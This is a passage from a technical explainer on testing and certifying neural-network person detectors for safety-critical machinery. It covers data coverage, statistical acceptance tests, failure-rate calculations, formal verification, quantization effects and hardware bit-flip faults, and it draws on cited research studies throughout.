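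Most combinations of three conditions remain unseen. There are 2,500 of them, and 25 images can contain at most 500. The following three images show how a dangerous combination can slip through:

| Image | Posture | Lighting | Clothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Crouching | Dim | Bright |
| 2 | Crouching | Bright | Dark |
| 3 | Standing | Dim | Dark |

Some images show workers crouching in dim light, some show workers crouching in dark clothing, and others show workers in dark clothing in dim light. A check for each pair of conditions finds nothing missing, although no image combines all three.

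*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024, in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club) uses coverage and other data-quality metrics to search for a network's weaknesses. Developers choose a metric and identify the kind of defect it can reveal. If the test data fall short of the metric's target, they add images and run the network on them. If its performance drops, they have found a weakness. They can then repeat the process with a metric for a different kind of defect.

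In the first case study, a network for recognising stop signs missed 3.33% of them in the original test data. The data contained no snow, so Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to the images, and the miss rate rose to 32.6%. Small disturbances designed to mislead the network made it falsely report a stop sign in 25.8% of cases. Sahu and Carlan also generated images to activate combinations of neurons that the test data had never activated, and the network missed 98.3% of the stop signs in these images. The 98.3% figure is hard to interpret because an image that triggers an unusual combination of neurons may not resemble anything on a real road. Sahu and Carlan recommend checking whether artificially created attacks could occur within the ODD, and these images need the same check.

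In the second case study, a network marks railway tracks and other objects in images from trains and trams. It scored 57.7% on 1,000 test images, based on how well the marked areas overlap with the true ones. Pairwise coverage was almost perfect, with 712 of 714 combinations present, but the weather labels included only sun, rain and cloud. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the score fell to 43.9%. With random sensor noise, it fell to about 5%.

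The 99.7% coverage was correct for the listed labels, but the list did not include fog. Coverage also doesn't measure quantity, since one image is enough to count a combination as covered. Sahu and Carlan suggest also counting the images for each situation, which solves the quantity problem but doesn't reveal labels missing from the list.

### Filling gaps with synthetic images

Both case studies used synthetic weather because the researchers lacked the resources to collect real images, and Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic images can serve as test data. In *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), which tests drone detectors, synthetic fog raised the miss rate by 12.7 percentage points and synthetic snow by 15.8 points, with almost no change in the share of false detections. But the real fog in the study by Mahin and colleagues hardly affected their car and pedestrian detectors overall, although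 scores for people fell by 9% to 13%. The tasks and probably the density of the fog differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that developers cannot infer the effect of real fog from a test with synthetic fog.

Synthetic images are more useful for finding weaknesses than for ruling them out. If artificial snow makes a network miss ten times as many stop signs, developers have a good reason to photograph signs in real snow. But a network unaffected by artificial snow may still miss signs in real snow.

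The main argument for simulation is that some scenes, such as a worker falling in front of a moving robot arm, are too dangerous to stage, so a factory cannot collect thousands of real images of them. To check the simulator, developers could stage safer scenes, such as a worker lying beside a switched-off arm, and simulate the same scenes. If the network misses about the same people in both versions, the simulated falls are more credible as evidence.

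### Whether any check can show completeness

Coverage checks compare a dataset with a list of conditions that people have written. One missing condition is enough to prove that the dataset is incomplete, but a dataset that covers the whole list may still lack conditions that nobody listed.

Random sampling avoids part of this problem. Schweighofer and colleagues require developers to describe how the input data arise, which technical conditions the inputs must meet and how a third party could draw independent samples. The test data count as representative if the developers drew them at random according to this description. Developers then don't have to think of fog in advance, because if 5% of the images in operation are foggy, about 5% of a large random sample will be too.

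However, rare conditions barely affect accuracy measured on a random sample. In an example from the same white paper, a factory makes 80% of its parts in blue and 20% in red. A network that inspects them can reach 80% accuracy on such a sample while getting every red part wrong. Developers can sample equal numbers of each colour, but then they again need to know beforehand that colour matters.

A random sample limits how common an overlooked condition can be. If a condition makes up a share *p* of all images, the probability that 10,000 independent images contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.03%. A camera that takes ten images a second records 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, and 0.03% of those is about 86 images, or almost nine seconds. A worker could therefore lie on the floor beside the arm for several seconds in every shift without appearing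 in the sample. Video frames are not independent, so the 10,000 images would have to come from 10,000 separate moments. Developers would need a separate calculation to find how many images they need to demonstrate a given failure rate.

Even the description behind the sample requires interpretation. Schweighofer and colleagues propose reading it as an "average informed user" would, a standard they borrow from product liability law. An assessor still has to judge whether "workers in the hall" includes a visitor in a wheelchair.

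For situations that the test data do not cover, Sahu and Carlan rely on a runtime monitor that rejects unfamiliar images. In their test with artificial snow, the network missed 7.9% of the stop signs in the images that the monitor accepted. This miss rate was far below 32.6%, but still more than twice the rate on the original test data.

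## Testing the trained network against a failure-rate target

Once the test data are sound, developers run the frozen model on them and count its errors. The count depends partly on chance, because another sample of images would have contained easier or harder cases. Before comparing the count with the minimum performance requirement, developers have to work out how much an easy sample could have lowered it for a network that is not good enough.

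### The acceptance test

Schweighofer and colleagues use a standard hypothesis test to check the trained network against the target failure rate. Developers first fix the threshold, then draw independent test images at random from the application domain (the conditions of use they have described). They keep these images away from everyone working on the network, because tuning the network to them would spoil the result, much as data leakage does.

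The null hypothesis is that the network's true performance in the application domain is no better than the threshold. The network passes only if its test result would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. The significance level, usually 5%, sets how unlikely the result must be. It is the largest risk developers accept of passing a network that is not good enough, and they have to choose it before they see the result.

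Suppose the threshold is 90% accuracy and the network gets 94 of 100 test images right. A network with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least this well with a probability of

P = Σ (k = 94 to 100) C(100, k) · 0.9ᵏ · 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.117

This probability, known as the p-value, is above 0.05, so the network does not pass. The same accuracy on twice as many images is stronger evidence:

| Test images | Correct | Observed accuracy | p-value | Passes at 5%? |
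| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 94 | 94% | 0.117 | No |
| 200 | 188 | 94% | 0.032 | Yes |

A failed test does not show that a network is bad. With 200 images, a network needs at least 188 right answers to pass, and one with a true accuracy of 94% would fail about four times in ten. With 400 images, the same network would fail about one time in eight. A small test set therefore mainly hurts developers of good networks, because the risk of passing a bad one is at most 5% for a test set of any size.

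That risk grows when developers test several requirements at once. If the robot's network has ten thresholds to meet, such as one for each kind of lighting, and truly misses them all, its chance of passing at least one test by luck can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the ten tests would then use a significance level of 0.5%, and 188 correct answers out of 200 would no longer be enough to pass. Testing successive versions of a network on the same images has the same problem.

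### The price of rare failures

A threshold of 90% is easy to test because errors are common. Safety functions need far lower failure rates, and the test set has to grow accordingly. In the best case, the network makes no mistake at all during the test. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, this probability must fall to 5%:

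(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 300,000

As a rule of thumb, the required number of trials is three divided by the target failure rate. A single failure during the test raises that number by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
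| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

For the robot, a trial is one person entering the area around the arm. If ten people enter every hour, 300,000 entries take 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years of continuous operation. If the target is a failure rate per hour instead, developers need 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which is 34 years for one robot or about four months for a hundred.

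Developers could save time by staging the entries. If somebody walked up to the arm every ten seconds, 300,000 entries would take five weeks. But the formula assumes independent trials, so repeating a situation the network already handles adds almost no evidence. If the test crew were a dozen people in the same few sets of work clothes, their thousandth walk would reveal little that the first hundred had not.

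A shortcut is to measure a failure rate high enough to estimate from a few thousand images, then calculate how rarely the network would fail many times in a row.

### Nine frames in a row

Kurzidem and colleagues tried this with their person detector. Their test set has 2,520 frames from a laboratory copy of a production hall, with 7,532 annotated people, about three per frame. The detector missed 1,897 of them, a miss rate of about 0.25.

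A detector that misses every fourth person is nowhere near their target, performance level b, so they propose to combine consecutive frames. The system would then overlook a person only if the detector missed them in every one of *n* frames. They look for the smallest *n* that satisfies

0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵

Eight frames give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and nine give 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, so they conclude that nine frames meet the requirement, provided the frames are statistically independent and the detector has no systematic errors.

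As in the stopped-car example, the condition fails because misses tend to persist. The detector has trouble with people who bend down to tie a shoe, and at ten images a second, someone who takes five seconds to do this appears in 50 nearly identical frames.

A small share of such people is enough to defeat the calculation. Suppose the detector always misses 1% of people, because of their pose or clothing, and misses the other 99% independently from frame to frame. To keep the overall miss rate at 0.2518, the rate for the other people must be 0.2443. The probability of missing a person in all *n* frames is then

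P = 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.2443ⁿ

| Frames combined | Missed in all of them, if frames are independent | Missed in all of them, if 1% of people are always missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 0.0004% | 1.0% |
| 11 | 0.00003% | 1.0% |

Adding frames never brings the last column below 1%, which is a thousand times Kurzidem and colleagues' limit of 10⁻⁵. The 1% is an assumption, but developers can measure the real share by counting the people the detector misses in nine consecutive frames.

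The inequality also compares two different quantities. Its left side is the probability of missing one person on one occasion, while performance level b is a rate of less than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. To convert one into the other, developers have to multiply by the number of occasions. With ten entries an hour, nine frames give

10 · 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour

This is four times the target, even if the frames are independent. Ten frames give 1.02 × 10⁻⁵, just above the target, and eleven meet it. The original nine frames would be enough only where no more than about two people an hour come near the arm.

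Combining frames also takes time. At ten images a second, nine frames take 0.9 seconds, but the robot has only half a second to stop. A faster camera could capture nine frames in that half second, but consecutive images would be even more alike, which would further weaken the assumption of independence. Combining frames would increase false alarms too. If each empty frame has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, and the frames are independent, a group of nine has an 8.6% chance of triggering at least one.

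The miss rate of 0.25 is a poor estimate of the miss rate in a factory, because the test set is deliberately difficult and not a random sample. The detector would probably miss fewer people on an ordinary day. A lower miss rate would not fix the calculation, because the 1% limit in the example remains even if the detector never misses anyone else.

The test set may also be less informative than its size suggests. If the 7,532 annotations contained only as much information as 250 independent ones, because the same few people appear repeatedly, the miss rate could plausibly be as high as 0.30. The probability of a miss in all nine frames would then be about 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the limit, before any correction for the number of entries.

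A sounder test treats each complete entry as one trial and counts it as a failure if the system does not detect the person in time. About 300 independent entries without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 1% per entry with 95% confidence, and that is a practical number to test. At ten entries an hour, however, the target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour allows only one failure per million entries, and demonstrating that takes three million entries without a failure. Kurzidem and colleagues consider purely quantitative proof infeasible for lack of test samples, and they treat the nine-frame result as only one step in development.

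### Separate estimates for separate situations

The people a detector always misses often have something in common, such as being in fog or crouching. An average miss rate over all conditions hides this, so developers can estimate the rate for each situation separately. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing the ODD into situations, such as "foggy, dawn or dusk", and counting how many people the detector finds and misses in each. They assume a constant failure rate only within each situation.

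The estimate of recall for each situation begins with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimated recall = (found + 1) / (found + missed + 2)

The two imaginary results hardly matter after thousands of observations, but they prevent extreme conclusions from just a few. In the data that Herd and colleagues used, only one truck appeared on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The plain recall would be 0%, but their formula gives one third. They also calculate an uncertainty, 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations. It is 0.67 for this truck, and a value of 1 would mean no evidence.

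Herd and colleagues first simulated a detector with known failure rates in eight situations. After 5,000 simulated observations, the estimates had settled close to the true values, with more uncertainty left in the rare situations. They then trained a recent detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a large collection of street scenes, and tested it on images held back from training. The results for people were:

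| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled recall looks precise, but it cannot be used to judge detection in fog, because it would still round to 0.653 even if the detector had missed all 22 people in the last row. It would also be wrong for places where fog is common. If one in five people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest on clear days, the overall recall would be 0.2 · 0.25 + 0.8 · 0.65 = 0.57.

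Although there are only 22 cases, they are enough to show a real weakness if they come from separate scenes. The true recall in fog at dawn or dusk then probably lies between 10% and 44%, and even 44% is far below the result for clear days. Developers could exclude such fog from the ODD or collect more images of it, but the pooled figure would not have shown them that either was needed.

Herd and colleagues also combine the situations into one overall estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. For people, this gives the same recall as pooling, 0.653, but about 21 times as much uncertainty. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the factor is between 15 and 25. The separate rows are more useful than the combined estimate, because the combined uncertainty for people is still only 0.0017, and an engineer who looked at that number alone could again overlook the fog.

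In operation, the system may not identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80% to clear weather and 20% to rain when the detector misses somebody, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for clear weather and 0.2 to the count for rain. Misclassifying the weather outright distorts the estimates more. If 1% of the clear-day results were misclassified as "foggy, dawn or dusk", about 42 easy cases would join the 22 hard ones, and the estimated recall for that category would double to about 0.51. Herd and colleagues tested such errors and found that they most affect rare situations, where a false impression of safety is most likely to go unnoticed.

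The method has other limits, most of which Herd and colleagues acknowledge. Like mAP, it doesn't account for how dangerous each miss is. It can reveal a weakness, such as missing people in dark clothing at night, only if the relevant condition is on the list, which is also true of a coverage check. Each added condition also multiplies the number of situations to test. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each of the 15,625 combinations from the earlier coverage example would take about 300 faultless trials per combination, or 4.7 million in total.

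### Calculating a bound from the training data

Because direct testing is so expensive, researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees that need less data. A generalisation bound is a formula that limits how much worse a network can perform on new data than on the data it has already seen. One of the simplest versions is

true error ≤ training error + √((C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here *m* is the number of independent training examples and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. *C*, the complexity, is the logarithm of the number of different networks that training could have produced. The more networks there are to choose from, the more easily training can find one that fits the examples by accident.

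For a neural network, *C* is very large. If a small network has a million parameters, each of which can take 256 values, *C* is 1,000,000 · ln 256, or about 5.5 million. With 100,000 training images, the square root is about 5.3, so the formula guarantees only that the true error is no more than 530 percentage points above the training error. This is correct but useless, since no error rate can exceed 100%. To guarantee a difference of no more than one percentage point, developers would need about 28 billion images.

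Using four times as many images only halves the difference. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) also notes these diminishing returns and concludes that useful bounds depend on better measures of complexity. One family of bounds, PAC-Bayes, treats the trained network as a random draw from a distribution of networks. *C* then roughly measures how far training has moved this distribution from its starting point, and can be much smaller.

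The formula also shows why separate test data is valuable. Developers choose the network before they run it on the test images, so there is only one network to consider and *C* is zero. With 100,000 independent test images and a risk of 5%, the difference between measured and true error is at most 0.4 percentage points.

The trial of such bounds most relevant to certification comes from MLEAP, a two-year research project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They studied networks for three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and keeping drones from colliding with other aircraft.

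Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, which gives some confidence that performance on the test data will persist. The bounds were inconclusive for deep neural networks, the kind that detects people in images. They also warn that some complexity measures are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a developer who used one to choose between two networks could pick the worse one.

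All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. The formula above holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it does not apply once the factory changes its lighting. Galibert and colleagues recommend adding hypothesis tests, simulations and an analysis of individual errors. They want developers who report 95% accuracy to examine how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed, which the nine-frame calculation also left out.

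### Proving a property for every nearby image

Formal verification works without sampling. A program examines the network's arithmetic and tries to prove that an output stays correct for every input in a defined region. Kurzidem and colleagues suggest a property of the same general kind, although they allow a few exceptions: noise below a certain strength should cause no more than 0.01% new errors. The full MLEAP report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives a general definition of such a sensitivity criterion. For an input *x* in the ODD and any other input *x′*,

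‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

In words, if two images differ by less than δ, the network's outputs for them differ by less than ε.

One common technique is to track ranges of values through the network. Suppose two pixels have brightnesses of 0.5 and 0.3, and each may change by up to 0.1. A neuron that adds them then outputs a value between 0.6 and 1.0. The program repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has a range for the final confidence value. If the lowest value in that range is above the detection threshold, the network detects the person in every image of the region.

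The ranges tend to become too wide on the way. If a neuron subtracts a value between 0.4 and 0.6 from that same value, the result is always zero, but a program that tracks only ranges gets −0.2 to 0.2. When the final range is too wide to be conclusive, the program can split the region in two and repeat the calculation on each half. Every split can double the work, so the program may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

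The annual competition for these programs gives a good picture of the problems that researchers now set them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, each with a total time limit of six hours. Four of them show the range:

| Network | Size | What the program has to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
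| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | The turn advice is right throughout a range of flight situations |
| Vision transformer, an image classifier | About 70,000 parameters, 3,072 inputs | The class stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| YOLO, an object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object after a small change to the image |
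| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | The class stays the same after changes to between one pixel and the whole image |

The programs cannot necessarily verify every network on the list. Some problems for the collision-avoidance networks originally took days to solve, although these networks have only 300 neurons each. The competition now allows 116 seconds per problem.

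The object detector is the closest to the robot's network, and its designers had to simplify it considerably. They replaced the main part of an older version of YOLO with a much smaller network and reduced the images to 2,704 pixels each. The detector that Herd and colleagues tested takes images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, which have nearly 400 times as many pixels.

EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) identified scale as the main obstacle to using formal methods in certification. A year later, Galibert and colleagues found that most proofs still covered only small regions around individual inputs. To verify larger networks, Duong (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, divides a network into parts and verifies them one after another. The program assumes a range for the values that pass between two parts, checks that the first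 part's outputs stay within it and then uses it as the input range for the second. In a test with seven networks and 140 properties, the program solved nearly seven times as many problems as the leading programs.

Within such a region, a proof is far stronger than any test because it covers every possible image. A 52 × 52 colour image has 8,112 colour values. If each can stay the same or move up or down by one step, there are 3⁸¹¹², or about 10³⁸⁷⁰, possible images. But they all look the same to a human eye. A worker who bends down or steps into shadow changes the image far more, so the proof no longer applies.

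To cover larger changes, some of the competition's problems put a second network in front of the one being checked. The second network generates images from a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. The program then has to consider only five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and it can check a range of distances at once. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it has the same weakness as other evidence from synthetic images.

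Proofs of stability also don't show whether the original answer was right. A network that misses a crouching worker however the pixels change satisfies the sensitivity criterion. Developers need labelled images to check which answers are correct, and a random sample to estimate how often the network gives correct answers. Galibert and colleagues therefore recommend combining formal and statistical methods. For the robot, a proof could show that ordinary camera noise will not make the network lose a worker it has detected, while the statistical test would estimate how many workers it fails to detect in the first place.

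Formal verification is most convincing for networks with few inputs, such as those for collision avoidance, where a program can sometimes cover the entire range of inputs. The program can also follow the network's decisions over several steps and check whether the aircraft could ever collide.

The verification programs can themselves contain errors. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. One set of problems consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so a program that "proves" one of them probably has a bug. The organisers also found that some programs reported outputs that differed from those the reference software computed for the same network and input. A proof or test result applies to the robot only if the robot's computer calculates the same outputs as the computer on which developers obtained the result.

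## Running the network on safe hardware and software

Developers usually train and test a network on a large computer with graphics processors, but the robot carries a small computer that has to save power and respond in time. Moving the model to the robot takes several conversions, each of which can alter its outputs. The robot's chip can also develop a fault years after the last test, or produce the right answer too late. A network that passed its acceptance test can therefore still fail to detect a worker when it runs on the robot.

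### From the training computer to the robot

| Step | What can change | How developers can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export | Operations that the file format leaves partly undefined | Compare the exported model with the original on the same images |
| Compression | Parameters and intermediate values, through rounding | Repeat the acceptance test on the compressed model |
| Compilation and libraries | The order of calculations and the approximation of functions | Compare outputs bit for bit or within a fixed margin |
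| Accelerator chip | Operations that the chip cannot execute | Run the test images on the chip itself |
| Preprocessing | Image size, colour order and brightness scale | Send raw camera images through both versions and compare the results |
| Sensor | Lens, exposure and the camera's own image processing | Test on new images from the robot's camera |

Export means saving the model's operations and parameters in a file that other tools can read, often in the ONNX format. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) points out that ONNX does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. The largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, so one tool might turn 127 + 1 into −128 while another keeps it at 127.

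Compression, or quantization, replaces the 32-bit numbers used in training with shorter ones. If a layer's weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs) lie between −1 and 1, 8-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of 256 values about 0.008 apart. Developers may not notice this step, because some tools quantize calculations on the fly for an accelerator (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023, *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*).

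In *No Attention, No Problem*, Karki, Ahmed and Jungeblut (2026) adapted recent YOLO detectors to an accelerator on a reconfigurable chip. They substituted simpler operations for several that the accelerator could not execute, and trained the modified networks. The substitutions lowered mAP by about 3 percentage points on average, and quantization to 8 bits lowered it by about 5 more. In the earlier projects they review, some detectors lost less than one point, but one fell from 41.8% to 17.7%. Developers therefore have to repeat the acceptance test on the quantized model. The quantization tool also needs sample images to set its scale, and taking them from the test data would be another form of data leakage.

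Compilers and libraries affect rounding. If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A network adds up millions of products, so a compiler that changes the order of the additions can change the output.

Preprocessing errors can be much larger. If the training software reads colours as red, green, blue and the robot's camera delivers them as blue, green, red, every orange safety vest reaches the network as blue. The network still runs exactly as trained, but on images unlike any in its training data.

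The camera can fail in several ways that need different countermeasures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies a gradual loss of light sensitivity as a random hardware fault and a failure of the camera's image processor as a systematic fault. Dirt on a sensor's cover exposes a functional insufficiency. Some cases, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside, fit more than one category.

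### Exact copies and permitted deviations

The simplest way to show that a trained model's test results hold on the device is to show that the device computes exactly the same outputs. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) tried this with a network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight from 14 flight parameters. They built nine versions with different processors, compilers, settings and number formats. Eight matched the trained model bit for bit on the test data. In the ninth, the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single instructions, which round once instead of twice. Turning this feature off restored the match.

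An exact match is hard to achieve, so the group's 2025 paper also allows a margin. If the trained model's largest error is *E* and the device's output differs from the trained model's by at most ε, the device's largest error is at most *E* + ε. For an earlier weight estimator, the permitted error was 1.0 and the trained model's was 0.55, which left about 0.45 for the device. Other performance measures were stricter, and the strictest left only 0.008. The researchers compared several number formats with that margin on 4,288 inputs:

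| Number format | Largest deviation | Within 0.008? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, with fewer digits and a wider range) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The result applies to the inputs they tried, and they acknowledge that the test set may not be the right sample for checking an implementation. They also propose a method for object detectors but did not test it on one. Engineers would shift the corners of every bounding box in the least favourable direction, recalculate average precision and find the largest shift at which it still meets the requirement.

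A detector outputs confidence scores as well as box corners. If the detection threshold is 0.5 and the training computer gives a crouching worker a confidence of 0.501, a drop of 0.002 on the device is enough to make the detector miss the worker. The robot's developers could avoid this problem by running the acceptance test on the quantized model and then requiring the device to reproduce that model's outputs exactly.

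### Flipped bits

Even an exact copy can change in use, because radiation or an unstable voltage can flip a bit in memory. The damage depends on which bit flips. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) explain in *RangeGuard* that a bfloat16 number consists of a sign *s*, an exponent *e* and a fraction *m*:

value = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × 1.m

In 32-bit floating point, 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126. Flipping the exponent's highest bit adds 128 to it, and the value becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping a fraction bit changes a value by at most 50%. In an 8-bit integer, the worst flip moves the value by 128 of its 256 steps, so quantizing to 8-bit integers removes the most extreme errors.

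A flipped weight affects every image until the computer reloads the model, whereas a flipped activation (an intermediate value the network calculates for one image) affects only that image. *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022), the most detailed of these experiments on object detectors, injected random single-bit flips into three detectors. Flipped activations silently changed the detections in 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and flipped weights did so in 1.5% to 4.2%.

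Average precision was a misleading measure of these faults. For one detector on KITTI's street scenes, flipped activations corrupted only 0.7% of images, but in those the detector lost a third of its correct detections on average, while its average precision over the whole dataset fell by less than 0.1 points. Another detector's average precision dropped from 89.4% to 34.4%, although flipped weights corrupted only about 3% of images, because the flips created many false boxes with high confidence. False boxes would stop the robot's arm unnecessarily, while lost detections would let it keep moving towards a worker.

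Permanent faults, such as a bit stuck at 1, can produce the same error in frame after frame. Qutub and colleagues found that about 3% of such faults in weights created false objects that persisted through a video. In some cases, the network also persistently missed real objects. Combining nine frames, as in the earlier calculation, gives no protection against a fault that affects all nine.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested a driver-assistance network in a simulator. Flipping two randomly chosen bits caused no accidents. When they searched for the most harmful bits and flipped them at dangerous moments, 85.5% of the simulations ended in a collision. These targeted flips show which bits most need protection. The random flips better indicate how often natural faults cause harm, although 400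 runs without an accident would only rule out an accident rate above about 0.75% per fault.

Single-bit flips are also too simple a model of faults in the processor itself. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor, using over three million simulator hours. Half of the corrupted outputs became zero. Of the corruptions that left an ordinary but wrong number, fewer than 40% changed only one bit. Only 1% of all corrupted outputs were infinite or "not a number", so a program that checks only for those values would miss almost all of them. The proportions may differ on the robot's smaller chip.

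Safety engineers need an hourly rate for these faults. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) keeps them in a separate branch of the fault tree from the network's own misses. Ko and colleagues cite a fleet of servers with 0.07 memory errors per device per month, or about 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If every error hit a weight and 4.2% of those errors were dangerous, the rate would be

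9.6 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.042 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour

This would use up 40% of the limit for performance level b and reach four times the SIL 2 limit, not counting ordinary misses. The estimate is rough, because many errors hit other data, while a flipped weight can affect many images.

### Protections and their cost

| Protection | Cost | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error-correcting memory | 6.25% extra storage in current graphics memory | Larger groups of flipped bits and errors in the arithmetic circuits |
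| Range check | A comparison for each checked value | Zeros and other plausible values |
| Checksum on each matrix multiplication | Roughly one extra row per matrix | Errors too small to distinguish from rounding |
| Duplicated computation | Twice the computation | Faults that affect both copies alike |
| Triplicated computation with a majority vote | Three times the computation | Faults that affect two or more copies alike |

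Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data. The usual code corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because this code cannot correct them, but a robot that stops when the memory reports an uncorrectable error would still be safe. Ko and colleagues describe faults that corrupt up to 32 bits in one block, more than the usual code can correct. Their method uses the same storage to record the approximate size of each value. It ignores small changes and replaces a badly corrupted value with a typical one from the right range.

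Memory protection cannot detect errors in arithmetic. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how a bit can flip while a processor adds up products. The memory then stores the wrong sum as if it were correct.

A checksum can catch some of these errors. Before the robot starts, a program adds up the rows of a weight matrix to form one extra row. The result for this row should equal the sum of the other results, apart from rounding, but it is hard to choose how much difference to tolerate. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) aimed to detect 90% of flipped exponent bits with fewer than one false alarm per million multiplications, but the method caught only 304 of 400, or 76%.

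Running two copies of the network detects any error that makes their results differ, and the robot arm can then stop. With three copies, the robot can keep working after one fails. To save computation, *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) triplicates only the most critical parameters. However, identical copies share the network's systematic faults, just as two controllers running the same program share its bugs.

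### Timing, tools and code coverage

A correct detection can prevent an injury only if it arrives before the arm hits someone. The helicopter network had to finish within one millisecond. Its loops have a fixed length, so every input takes the same number of steps. The running time can still vary when data are missing from the processor's fast memory or other programs compete for access. Valot and colleagues measured the running time and note that full certification would also need a worst-case time with margins for these effects.

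Detectors have additional steps, such as removing overlapping boxes, which can take longer in a crowded scene. Karki and colleagues cite a system whose accelerator processed 195 images a second, while the complete system processed about 24. Nine frames would take 0.05 seconds at the accelerator's rate but 0.38 seconds at the complete system's rate, leaving the robot only 0.12 seconds of its half second to stop. The developers therefore have to measure the total time from camera to brake, and the arm should stop if a result arrives late.

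The tools that produce the software can also introduce faults. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is reliable enough for developers to skip some checks on its output. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA expects developers to qualify the training environment only if they rely on it as evidence. Developers can instead test the finished model thoroughly. Conversion tools run after training, so developers must qualify them or check their output.

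The helicopter team used a qualified code generator, which let them skip the low-level tests of the generated code. They kept the weights in a separate file so they could retrain the network without changing the program. This works only if new weights stay within the limits for which the team showed that no calculation overflows. A checksum verifies the file at power-on. A robot that runs for weeks between restarts would have to repeat the check during operation to catch later changes.

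Under aviation's software standard, developers also measure how much of the code their tests execute. This shows little about a network, as the ten images in *DeepXplore* illustrated, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Coverage remains useful for the ordinary code around the network, where it would show, for example, that no test had triggered the command that stops the arm when the camera delivers no image.

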